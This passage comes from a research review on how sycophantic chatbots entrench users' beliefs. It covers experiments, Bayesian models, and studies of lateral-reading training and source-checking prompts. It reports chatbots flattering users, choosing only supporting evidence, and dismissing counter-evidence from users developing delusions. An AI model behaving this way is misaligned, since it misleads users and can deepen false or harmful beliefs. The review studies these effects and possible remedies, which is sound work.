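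The chatbots also differed in how strongly they agreed with users. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave users 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it, so they still saw many opposing arguments. Rathje and colleagues instructed theirs to validate users, and traced its effect to facts that favoured one side. Perhaps a modest number of counterarguments is enough to stop people from becoming more extreme. No experiment has yet varied that number in small steps to see where entrenchment begins.

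The beliefs were also of different kinds. A participant who leans towards sending a stranger little money formed that view a minute ago, about a task she had never seen before, so almost anything the chatbot tells her may be new. Most Americans have held a view on abortion for years and have heard the main arguments against it. They may welcome a chatbot's supporting facts and be unmoved by the occasional counterargument. Stating an attitude also costs nothing, whereas many of the choices involved real money. People can say they strongly favour something and still choose cautiously when money is at stake.

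It is hard to test a remedy on an ordinary chatbot because A − N may be small or negative. If A − N is half a point, a remedy that lowers extremity by one point has a share undone of 200 percent, and a slightly different sample could change that to −200 percent. If A − N is negative, as it was for choices, there is no added extremity to undo. A useful test therefore needs a chatbot that measurably entrenches beliefs, and some evidence that people use similar chatbots outside the laboratory. The agreeable chatbot of Cheng and colleagues comes closest to meeting both requirements, but their study had no neutral group, so they could not measure A − N.

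### How long entrenchment lasts

Participants in these experiments rated their beliefs immediately after chatting or reading a reply. The best evidence on longer use is a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a paper led by Lujain Ibrahim. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no AI chats.

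Among people with the agreeable chatbot, certainty stayed flat or slipped slightly from one session to the next, whereas it should have risen if repeated agreement steadily built it up. Their certainty was higher than that of people with the challenging chatbot but did not differ significantly from that of people with the neutral one. Their intellectual humility was also no different from the neutral group's (d = 0.01). They did not come to rate themselves as further above the average person, an effect Rathje and colleagues had found after brief conversations.

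The researchers wiped the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot could not build on what a user had told it the week before. Many people now use chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and three weeks with one of those might have produced different results.

Repeated use did change how people related to others. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI relative to friends and family (d = 0.19) and less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (d = 0.20). In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single agreeable conversation made participants feel more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Friends and relatives are outside sources too, and may be the only ones available for a personal problem. An agreeable chatbot could therefore make a belief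 last longer by making people less interested in a second opinion, even if it doesn't increase their certainty further.

The three-week experiment cannot show whether that happens, because its certainty ratings measure how sure people felt at the end of a session and do not track a particular belief from one week to the next. None of these experiments reports checking days or weeks later whether a belief that an agreeable chatbot had strengthened was still stronger.

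Without that information, researchers cannot judge how long a remedy needs to work. In the invented example, the chatbot adds ten points and the remedy removes three, or 30 percent. Two weeks later, the remedy's benefit might have shrunk to one point. That would be half of the chatbot's effect if the effect had faded to two points, but only a tenth if all ten points remained. Following up only the people who had the remedy could not distinguish these cases. Researchers would also have to follow up, at the same time, the people who had only the agreeable chat and those who had no such chat.

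## Why agreement raises certainty, and what outside evidence should do

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to show how a chatbot can make users too certain just by choosing examples that fit what they already think. Their model also implies two ways to remove the extra certainty.

### A biased sample taken for a fair one

Suppose a user has some initial evidence, d₀, and on that basis gives a hypothesis h the probability p(h | d₀). A new piece of evidence, d₁, arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new belief:

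p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

To update their beliefs, the user multiplies their old belief in each rival hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis and draws its examples from the world. As the examples accumulate, the user's belief settles on whichever hypothesis fits the world best. An agreeable chatbot starts from the user's favoured hypothesis, h*, and supplies examples of the kind we would expect if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates their belief as if the examples had been drawn from the world. The user's reasoning is faultless but circular, because the chatbot used the belief to choose the evidence that now supports it. The model doesn't assume that the user is lazy or wants to be right.

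Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples leave the average belief of a large group exactly where it was. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 50 percent chance that closing a town centre to cars hurts trade. Fifty tell the chatbot that it does and fifty that it doesn't. Each gets one example, which has a two-in-three chance of supporting the view they stated. A supportive example raises a person's confidence in that view from 50 to 67 percent, and an unsupportive one lowers it to 33. On average, the first fifty now put the chance of harm at 56 percent and the other fifty at 44, so the average of all 100 is still 50, but every person is more certain than before. With more examples, individuals move towards near-certainty, some of them in the wrong direction.

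### Two routes back

A remedy's effect on belief is easier to work out using odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the woman with the traffic plan starts at even odds on whether the shops would keep their trade. The chatbot names three towns where trade held up, and she takes each as 2 to 1 evidence. Her odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If she then finds an equally strong independent report of a town where trade fell, her odds halve to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

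She might instead ask what the chatbot would have told her if she had opposed the plan. If it would have found three towns where trade collapsed, she would have heard agreement whatever the truth was. Each example then has a ratio of 1 to 1, meaning she was equally likely to hear it whether or not she was right, so she should return to even odds without consulting any outside source. The table shows both fresh evidence and discounting. The share undone is measured against someone who had no chat and stayed at 50 percent.

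| What she does after the three agreeable examples | Odds | Belief | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 8 to 1 | 89% | 0% |
| Adds one contrary item | 4 to 1 | 80% | 23% |
| Adds two contrary items | 2 to 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Adds three contrary items | 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Discounts them fully, with no outside source | 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Discounts them fully and adds one contrary item | 1 to 2 | 33% | 143% |

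A perfectly rational person who follows a prompt and reads one good contrary article, and believes it, will still be 80 percent sure. Such a small drop in an experiment would therefore not show that the reader had resisted the evidence. The next two pieces of evidence would each lower her certainty by more percentage points than the first did, because evidence changes a percentage less when it is near 100.

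The table also assumes that the outside items are contrary. An honest search might turn up three more towns where trade held up, in which case she ought to stay confident. Her score would not fall, but it would no longer count as entrenchment because she would have better grounds for it. Discounting is more limited, since it can return her to her starting point but cannot help her judge whether the plan is any good.

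Lateral reading mainly supplies new evidence, while a warning label is meant to make people discount the chatbot's agreement. An instruction to consider the opposite could do either, depending on how a user follows it. If she asks herself what the chatbot would have told an opponent of the plan, she is discounting its agreement. If she thinks of reasons against the plan, she is recalling evidence from memory. An accuracy nudge only prompts her to stop and think, so it can help only if she then discounts the agreement or considers other evidence.

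Outside evidence counts as new only if a person's existing belief did not influence which evidence they found, as it would if they used a slanted search query. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that asking people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited effect.

### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with 557 people and a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers that go up by two. Participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, then got another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. There were three rounds, so each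 person saw only two sequences after the first.

The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those sequences. If someone had guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
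| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 percent found the rule.

The results are strong for confidence and weaker for discovery. Confidence differed between the confirming and contradicting groups by a d of 1.04, a large effect from two short rows of numbers. Discovery rates in those groups, 8.4 and 14.1 percent, did not differ significantly. The fivefold gap in discovery between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is large enough to take seriously, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

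Random sequences greatly lowered people's confidence, but about 70 percent of those who saw them still missed the rule. Unselected evidence was much better at removing false certainty than at leading people to the truth, which is encouraging for a remedy that only has to undo entrenched beliefs.

Surprisingly, random sequences lowered confidence more than sequences chosen to contradict the guess. One possible reason is that 2-8-14 suggests a simple new guess, that the numbers go up by equal steps, whereas an irregular sequence suggests none. Participants rated whatever rule they currently favoured, so a fall in confidence may reflect doubt about a new guess as well as the old one. About 16 percent of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of the confirming group. Even if the missing people had not changed their confidence at all, the average fall would still have been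 about 48 points.

A more serious limitation for this question is that each participant used only one kind of chatbot. The experiment shows that unselected evidence stops certainty from building up, but it didn't test whether such evidence reduces certainty that an agreeable chatbot has already produced. The beliefs participants gave up were also just guesses about numbers, made a few minutes earlier.

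### How far an ideal reasoner can go wrong

Chandra and colleagues simulated longer conversations, each with 100 rounds, about a single yes-or-no question. The user is an ideal reasoner who starts out 50 percent sure of each answer. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of information, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. With probability π it gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she stated, and otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

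Each item is weak evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a user who takes the replies at face value must see twelve more items for the false claim than against it to become 99 percent sure it is true. The rates depend on settings like these, which the researchers chose because they seemed plausible.

With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. With one that could invent evidence, the rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and rose to half of all conversations at π = 1. At π = 1 the user received no real information, and her earliest statements determined which answer she became sure of. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every π above zero, so agreeing with her added to the harm done by false evidence.

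Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but not to the impartial level, even at π = 0.1, because the chatbot could still choose which true statement to present. When the user voices the false opinion, a randomly chosen item supports her 40 percent of the time, while a chatbot that can choose between two true items will find a supportive one 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²).

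The researchers then gave the user full knowledge of how an agreeable chatbot behaves, but she had to infer during the conversation how often this one behaved that way. This lowered the rate considerably, though it stayed above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher π the rate declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. The typical informed user learned to ignore a very agreeable chatbot and stayed near 50 percent, which is a pure case of the discounting route.

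Combining the two protections did not remove the risk either. With an informed user and a truthful chatbot, the rate was above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Truthful chatbots were more dangerous to informed users than ones that made things up, probably because bias is harder to detect in selected truths. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, though they treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

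A user who correctly discounts a truthful but agreeable chatbot gives its support less weight but doesn't ignore it. Suppose the chatbot always picks the more pleasing of its two items. It will find support 84 percent of the time if the user is right and 64 percent if she is wrong, so its support is worth about 1.3 to 1, less than the 1.5 to 1 she would naively assume. Its rare objections deserve extra weight, 2.25 to 1 against her, because it contradicts her only when both items go against her.

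The simulated user has no outside source, but the same numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect one could have. Unselected outside items would point to the truth six times in ten, so every ten would reduce the false side's lead by two. Someone twelve items ahead on the false side, who still took everything in the chat at face value, would need about sixty to return to even odds. A single source that favored the truth by about 130 to 1 would also be enough. A couple of ordinary articles would hardly change such a person's belief unless they also led them to reconsider what the chatbot had told them.

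### Whether people discount

Economists have studied discounting with sources much simpler than a chatbot. In experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess and left out most of the others. Everyone knew this rule and had passed a test on it.

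In one round, participants who had guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two other numbers were hidden and had to be below 100, so the best estimate was 110. Participants answered 119 on average, while a comparison group that saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers averaged 110. Across rounds, people tended either to correct fully for the hidden numbers or to ignore them entirely, and feedback on earlier rounds did not help. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half.

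That result is promising for short prompts, since the reminder contained no new evidence. But these participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show, so once they thought of the hidden numbers they could estimate them. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested what happens without that knowledge. Their 186 students guessed whether an urn held 10, 40 or 60 percent red balls. The computer showed them every red ball it drew but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones.

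Students who knew this rule guessed "60 percent" 31 percent of the time, close to the correct rate of one third. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed it 53 percent of the time, and those told nothing did so 57 percent of the time. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew as they saw more balls. Knowing that some draws were hidden helped very little unless students also knew how those draws had been selected.

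A warning label puts chatbot users in much the same position as the students who knew only that some draws were hidden. This may be one reason such labels did little to change beliefs in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Regular users might learn the rule from experience, as Conlon and Schwardmann propose, though their evidence is correlational. To test the chatbot directly, a user could also open a new chat and argue for the opposite view, though none of these experiments tried this. If the chatbot agrees just as readily, its earlier agreement was no evidence for the original view.

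Outside evidence might itself lead users to discount what a chatbot told them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that users who think carefully will distrust a chatbot's praise when it conflicts with external sources. If the woman finds a well-known town that the chatbot failed to mention, she has one contrary item and also a reason to doubt the three supporting ones. In the table, she ends at 80 percent if she only adds the contrary item, and at 33 percent if she also discounts the supporting ones.

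If she takes the article back to the same chat, she could lose some of the benefit of having found it, because the chatbot may dismiss it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence in conversations with people who were developing delusions.

### Influence through feeling understood

This explanation assumes that people treat an agreeable chatbot as a source of evidence. The main alternative, suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that the chatbot influences people by making them feel understood. Their warnings had no detectable effect on that feeling and hardly changed beliefs. This result fits their suggestion, but it fits equally well with people failing to discount the chatbot's agreement, because people can trust a source less and still not know how much to correct for it.

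*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* allows a better test because it measured both feelings and certainty. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39), but no higher for information. So people can feel that a chatbot made them surer without thinking it gave them more information. Biased information could still explain the added certainty, since a biased selection of facts may not seem larger than a balanced one.

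Over the paper's three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot, but their certainty did not grow. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of their shift towards taking personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family, and certainty did not explain that shift. Feeling understood seems to be a good explanation of why people go back to these chatbots, but a poorer one of why they become more certain.

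Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured opinions directly. Their 616 participants in Britain either recorded their own views on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. One version of the chatbot had no assigned position, and the others were told to take one side or the other. People moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. Its validating manner was associated with how they experienced the conversation, but not with how much they changed their minds. This null result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every conversation was validating, leaving few others for comparison. The experiment also tested persuasion, which is a different process from entrenching a view people already hold.

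These findings are consistent with those of Rathje and colleagues, who found that agreement without facts had no detectable effect on political views. Personal quarrels are the most likely exception, because the belief is about one's own conduct. Even in quarrels, though, Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Biased selection therefore occurs in quarrels too, and could explain some of the effect.

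The two explanations also overlap. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people can take an adviser's agreement as a sign that they don't need to think again. Someone who sees the chatbot as an impartial expert would take "you were right to be upset" as evidence as well as comfort.

For politics and practical decisions, the evidence favours selection of content as the main reason agreement raises certainty. For quarrels, the cause is still an open question, and it affects what to expect from outside sources. If the cause is selection, contrary facts should lower certainty in proportion to their strength, even if a web page presents them coldly and the user remains fond of the chatbot. If the cause is feeling understood, the same page should have little effect, and a friend who listens well and then disagrees should have a much larger one.

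An experiment could separate these predictions by using an agreeable chatbot to strengthen people's beliefs. One group would then read contrary facts on a plain web page, while another would hear the same facts from a person who first shows that they understand the participant's view. A comparison group would need to hear from an equally understanding person who offers no contrary facts, since warmth alone might change how certain people feel.

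## Training people to check sources: effects and how long they last

Courses in lateral reading make students far more likely to leave an unfamiliar web page and find out who runs it. They also improve students' judgments of such pages, but by a smaller amount. Few researchers have tested whether the skill lasts, and none of the trials below measured whether it changes opinions students already held.

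### What the courses teach

Students who leave an unfamiliar page to look up its source often start with Wikipedia, then either return to the page or drop it. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers worked out this procedure from screen recordings of professional fact-checkers in New York and Washington. Fact-checkers also read down the list of search results before choosing one, a habit called click restraint. This is sensible because, as Panizza and colleagues point out, websites can push themselves up the list to attract visitors.

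Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested a course that teaches lateral reading in four moves. Students look for trusted coverage of the claim, find the original version of a story or photograph, investigate the source, and start again if the search leads nowhere. The course also tells them to treat a strong emotional reaction as a cue to check. Brodsky and colleagues did not score this habit, although it may be the most useful one for chatbot users, who could learn to be wary when it feels good to be told they are right.

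One test item was an article on a site called Big League Politics about a child's skull at an alleged sex-trafficking bunker in Tucson. A student who had taken the course left the page and looked the site up on Wikipedia. The brief entry said that employees of Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, had founded the site. This indicated the site's political leanings but not whether the story was true, so the student searched for the headline and found that the fact-checking site Snopes had called the story false.

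The same steps can also help students trust a true story. Another item reported that a school district had armed its students with rocks, which sounds invented. A student searched for a few key words, found that other news organisations had covered the story, and could then trust the article more.

### The average effect and its spread

The meta-analysis by Fendt and colleagues covers 17,120 people and compares lateral reading with three older approaches. Historical thinking teaches students to read documents as historians do. Sourcing teaches them to ask who made a document, when, and why. Multiple document literacy teaches them to combine texts that may conflict.

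| Approach | Studies | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 | −0.47 to 1.16 |

Lateral reading has the highest average, but its lead is uncertain. It beat the other three approaches combined by 0.18, with a p-value of 0.093. Fendt and colleagues count this as significant because they set their threshold at 10 percent instead of the usual 5.

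They also checked for publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Small studies did not show suspiciously large effects, and a procedure that fills in apparently missing results added none. A third method lowered the overall average effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

A fourth check, the z-curve, is less reassuring. It uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran would be significant. The estimate was 16 percent, with an interval from 6 to 32 percent, whereas 51 percent of the reported results were significant. A gap that large usually suggests that some unfavourable results are missing, so the true average may well be lower than 0.42, although Fendt and colleagues conclude that publication bias is unlikely in this field. These checks covered all 64 studies together, so they provide little information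 about lateral reading in particular.

The prediction interval is more useful than the average for someone planning a course. If true effects follow a bell curve, the overall interval of −0.33 to 1.17 implies that about one result in eight would fall below zero, meaning that trained students did worse on that measure than students without the training. About two in five would exceed 0.5. For lateral reading alone, about one in ten would fall below zero and slightly more than half would exceed 0.5.

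Copying the features of successful courses would not remove much of that risk, because the factors Fendt and colleagues examined, including the students' education, the setting and the teaching format, together explained very little of the variation. Before a whole district adopts the course, a sensible planner would try it in a few classes and compare them with similar classes that don't take it.

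The averages also combine different outcomes. Across all four approaches, training had an average effect of 0.51 on how people search but only 0.29 on whether they judge credibility correctly. Individual trials show the same gap.

### Checking and getting it right

Wineburg and colleagues tested their six one-hour lessons in the government classes of an urban school district. Their summary describes the analysis as cluster-randomised, meaning that groups of students, rather than individuals, were randomly assigned. Students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content. The tests covered more than lateral reading. In one task, students compared a government chart on the minimum wage with an infographic that named no source. In another, they chose between a well-referenced Wikipedia article on gun control and a National Rifle Association text on a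 personal page at Duke University.

In a study by Brodsky and colleagues, four instructors at a public university in the north-eastern United States each taught the lateral reading course to some of their first-year civics classes and the usual material to others. The course took six class sessions and three homework assignments; 136 students took it and 94 did not. Before and after, students rated how far they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. An explanation scored 1 if it only reacted to the content, 3 if the student had searched elsewhere but reached the wrong verdict, and 4 if the student had searched elsewhere and reached the right one.

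Afterwards, students who had taken the course averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. This difference is a d of about 1.5, far above the averages in the meta-analysis, but it is inflated because students who reached the right verdict by studying the page alone could not score above 2. The scores therefore reflect use of the method as well as good judgement. Fendt and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring for mixing the two.

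The proportion of students who got full marks is easier to interpret. On the fake news item, 44 percent of students who had taken the course searched and answered correctly, compared with 1 percent of those who had not. On an item about a claim from an advocacy group, the figures were 14 percent and 1 percent. Even though the assignment was about judging online content, 39 percent of those who took the course did not get full marks on any of the four items.

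Students who attempted more of the homework did better. *Associations Between Online Instruction in Lateral Reading Strategies and Fact-Checking COVID-19 News* (2021), a study of 221 college students who took lessons online, found the same pattern. Practice may be the reason, but it may also be that conscientious students both do more homework and check sources more carefully.

Breakstone and colleagues added four one-hour online lessons to a college nutrition course. The study had no comparison group, and its results cover only the 87 students who completed every part. One test item was a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change and has received money from fossil fuel companies. Before the lessons, 3 students looked outside the site, and afterwards 67 did. Only 36 of those 67 raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 either concluded that it was credible or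 rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

That item was about climate change and the lessons were about nutrition, so the habit transferred to a new subject. The habit also transferred in *Measuring what matters*, which describes ninth-grade biology students who had five one-hour lessons over a school year. The number who tried to look up the backers of a similar climate website rose from 8 of 109 to 67 of 109. Some of them found the decisive evidence against the site but took it as a reason to trust the site, because engineers worked for it or large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded it.

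Someone who wants to keep a belief could be more likely to make the same mistake. Searching can also lead people to poor sources, especially when they know little about the subject.

People's own reports of how they check sources are unreliable. Before the civics course, students said that they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7 percent searched and reached the right verdict on at least one item. After the course, students who had succeeded on at least one item did not report checking more often than those who had succeeded on none. This weakens one finding in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, that people who took an online course rated their skills more highly afterwards, while a comparison group's ratings stayed level.

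### A pop-up instead of a course

Six of the 64 studies in the meta-analysis used passive formats such as a video or a written prompt, which took about 17 minutes on average. Their average effect was 0.37, close to the 0.46 for courses spread over several sessions. Fendt and colleagues suggest that the short formats may look effective partly because researchers often test people immediately afterwards. For lateral reading, the effect rose by about 0.10 for every additional 100 minutes of training.

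Panizza and colleagues tested their pop-up in two experiments. In the first, 2,384 people in the United Kingdom each judged the scientific validity of one of nine Facebook posts on topics such as climate change, the coronavirus and nutrition. Everyone knew they could leave the page to look things up. Some first saw tips on lateral reading and click restraint. Others saw no tips, but could double their £0.70 fee by judging the post correctly.

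Across both experiments, with 5,387 people in total, the tips and the money each led more people to use fact-checkers' strategies. The money made verdicts more accurate overall, while the tips did so only when the source of the post was unknown. People who received both did better still, which suggests that a method and a reason to use it each help.

With an agreeable chatbot, the source is well known and the user has little motive to check. The evidence on searching is also weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because Panizza and colleagues identified lateral reading mainly from participants' own reports, though they worded the questions so that neither answer seemed expected.

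### How long the skill lasts

Most of these trials tested students soon after the training. In the civics course, the final test came two weeks after the last lesson on checking. Fendt and colleagues name only three of their 64 studies as having a delayed test and do not calculate an average for delayed effects.

One of the three is *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), which followed 2,278 middle and high school students through a curriculum called CTRL-F. Lateral reading rose from 11 percent to 59 percent a week after the curriculum ended, according to *The Evidence*, a summary by CIVIX, which runs the curriculum. Of these students, 994 took another test an average of six weeks after finishing.

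Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested students after a longer delay and much less training. Classes in Sweden spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop, followed by a discussion with their teacher, and took a test three months later. The analysis covers 459 students, including some who played a game about disinformation instead and some in a comparison group.

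Two studies of related skills followed participants for longer. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports on ten lessons about judging claims that a treatment works, taught in Kenyan schools. *Individualistic Versus Collaborative Learning in an eHealth Literacy Intervention for Older Adults* tested a course on finding and judging health information online.

| Study | Training | Delay | What remained |
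|---|---|---|---|
| Brodsky and colleagues, Canada | Lateral reading curriculum | About six weeks | Lateral reading had not declined |
| Nygren and colleagues | Half-hour fact-checking workshop | Three months | No significant gain in judging news, and no reported increase in the use of checking tools |
| *Individualistic Versus Collaborative Learning* | Health information course for older adults | Six months | Three of five scores fell significantly; the fall in website evaluation was not significant |
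| *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* | Ten lessons on health claims | One year | 53.2 percent passed the test, down from 61.7 percent |

The Canadian result is encouraging, but fewer than half of the students took the later test, and their classes may have been the more committed ones. The result also concerns how often students used the strategies, so it does not show that their verdicts stayed as accurate.

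The Swedish result is harder to interpret. An earlier study of the same workshop found an effect of d = 0.65 on an immediate test, so the effect may have faded. But Nygren and colleagues did not test students straight after the workshop, so it may never have worked in these classes. They had also planned for 1,000 students, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but had fewer than half that number and could have missed an effect somewhat larger than 0.33.

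After a year, the Kenyan pass rate had held up well, although it includes students who would have passed without the lessons. These studies suggest that a full course can teach a skill that lasts for weeks and perhaps much longer, while half an hour of teaching is probably not enough. The comparison is rough because the courses also differed in content and the follow-ups came at different times. Nygren and colleagues recommend repeated practice spread over time but did not test it.

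### Judging a page and revising an opinion

In these trials, researchers typically show students content they have not seen before and ask whether to trust it. Breakstone and colleagues, for example, asked, "Is this website a trustworthy source for learning about global warming?" Students did not have to say what they thought about global warming, so a student who doubted that humans were causing it could correctly reject the site without changing their mind.

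The meta-analysis has the same limit. Fendt and colleagues sorted its outcomes into search behaviour, reasoning about credibility, knowledge about sources, and judgements of credibility, but not opinions on the topic itself. They also wanted to test whether prior beliefs changed how well training worked, but too few studies had recorded those beliefs, and only two had asked about political opinions. The pooled results therefore can't show whether people check a page they agree with as carefully as one they disagree with. This matters here because an agreeable chatbot mostly produces text that its user agrees with.

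Panizza and colleagues came a little closer, because their participants judged scientific claims rather than websites. Each person gave a single rating, after any searching, so the experiment could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. Anecdotal evidence suggests that students use the skill outside lessons. CIVIX quotes a teacher whose pupils were pleased to have debunked claims they overheard their parents discussing. But those pupils were checking other people's beliefs, which is probably more enjoyable than checking their own.

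None of the 64 studies used a large language model, and the other trials described here did not apply lateral reading to a chatbot's answers. Two of the four moves, looking for trusted coverage and finding the original, should also work on the claims in a chatbot's reply, but they would not reveal what the reply left out. If the woman with the traffic plan confirms that shops did not lose business in a town her chatbot named, she may end up more certain than before.

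A direct test would randomly assign classes to a lateral reading course or to ordinary lessons. Some weeks later, some students from each group would discuss an opinion they already held with an agreeable chatbot, while others would have no relevant chat. Researchers would record whether students checked other sources without being told to, and measure how extreme and certain their opinions were before the chat, after it and again weeks later. Showing half of the chatbot users the line "check other sources" would test whether such a prompt helps only people who have learned how to check them.

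## What people find when they are told to look elsewhere

A prompt to "check other sources" can weaken a belief only if the user notices it, acts on it, types a search, finds good material and then revises the belief. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and users seem most likely to fail at acting and searching. They seldom open another source, and those who search often word the query so that the results match what they already think. People who do read different material usually change their views somewhat, at least on topics they don't feel strongly about.

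Some of this evidence comes from chatbots and some from search engines and news articles. None of the chatbots had instructions to be agreeable.

### Noticing the line and acting on it

None of these studies recorded whether users read a fixed notice under a chatbot's reply. The closest measure is how often they hover over a reference. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid most attention to references on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22 percent and clicked about 12 percent. Both rates were below 25 percent on every platform, even though the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

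Twelve students are too few for precise figures, but a larger experiment found something similar. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with links to real web pages. People opened a link in about 26 percent of the tasks that offered any, and 189 people never opened one. In a separate study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, and the rate was 64 percent. The tasks differed, but being observed probably made people more diligent.

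Surveys are much more encouraging. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they check AI output at least sometimes and 13 percent said they always do. *When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, also in May 2025, and only 39 said they never verify its answers. Rates were also high in Kenya and Nigeria, where *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 91.5 percent of users who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers reported verifying output, compared with 80.8 percent of other users.

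These figures can all be right. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check "sometimes", while a click rate is the share of answers in which someone opened a link. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 39 percent of people opened a link at least once. Click rates also miss people who search in a new tab, and Warren and colleagues' respondents reported looking for more information online as one of their most common methods. But people may also exaggerate how much they check, as the students in the civics course did. The click rates are therefore a better guide to what a prompt under a reply would achieve, although they too come from users who weren't prompted to check.

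Users seem to like advice to check results more than a general warning. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Favourable marks outnumbered unfavourable ones by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to check, and one complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The researchers did not test whether people who liked a phrase would follow it.

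### Checking an answer one agrees with

Indirect evidence suggests that people check less when a chatbot agrees with them. None of these researchers tested this directly, for example by randomly giving people a reply that agreed or disagreed with them and counting their searches.

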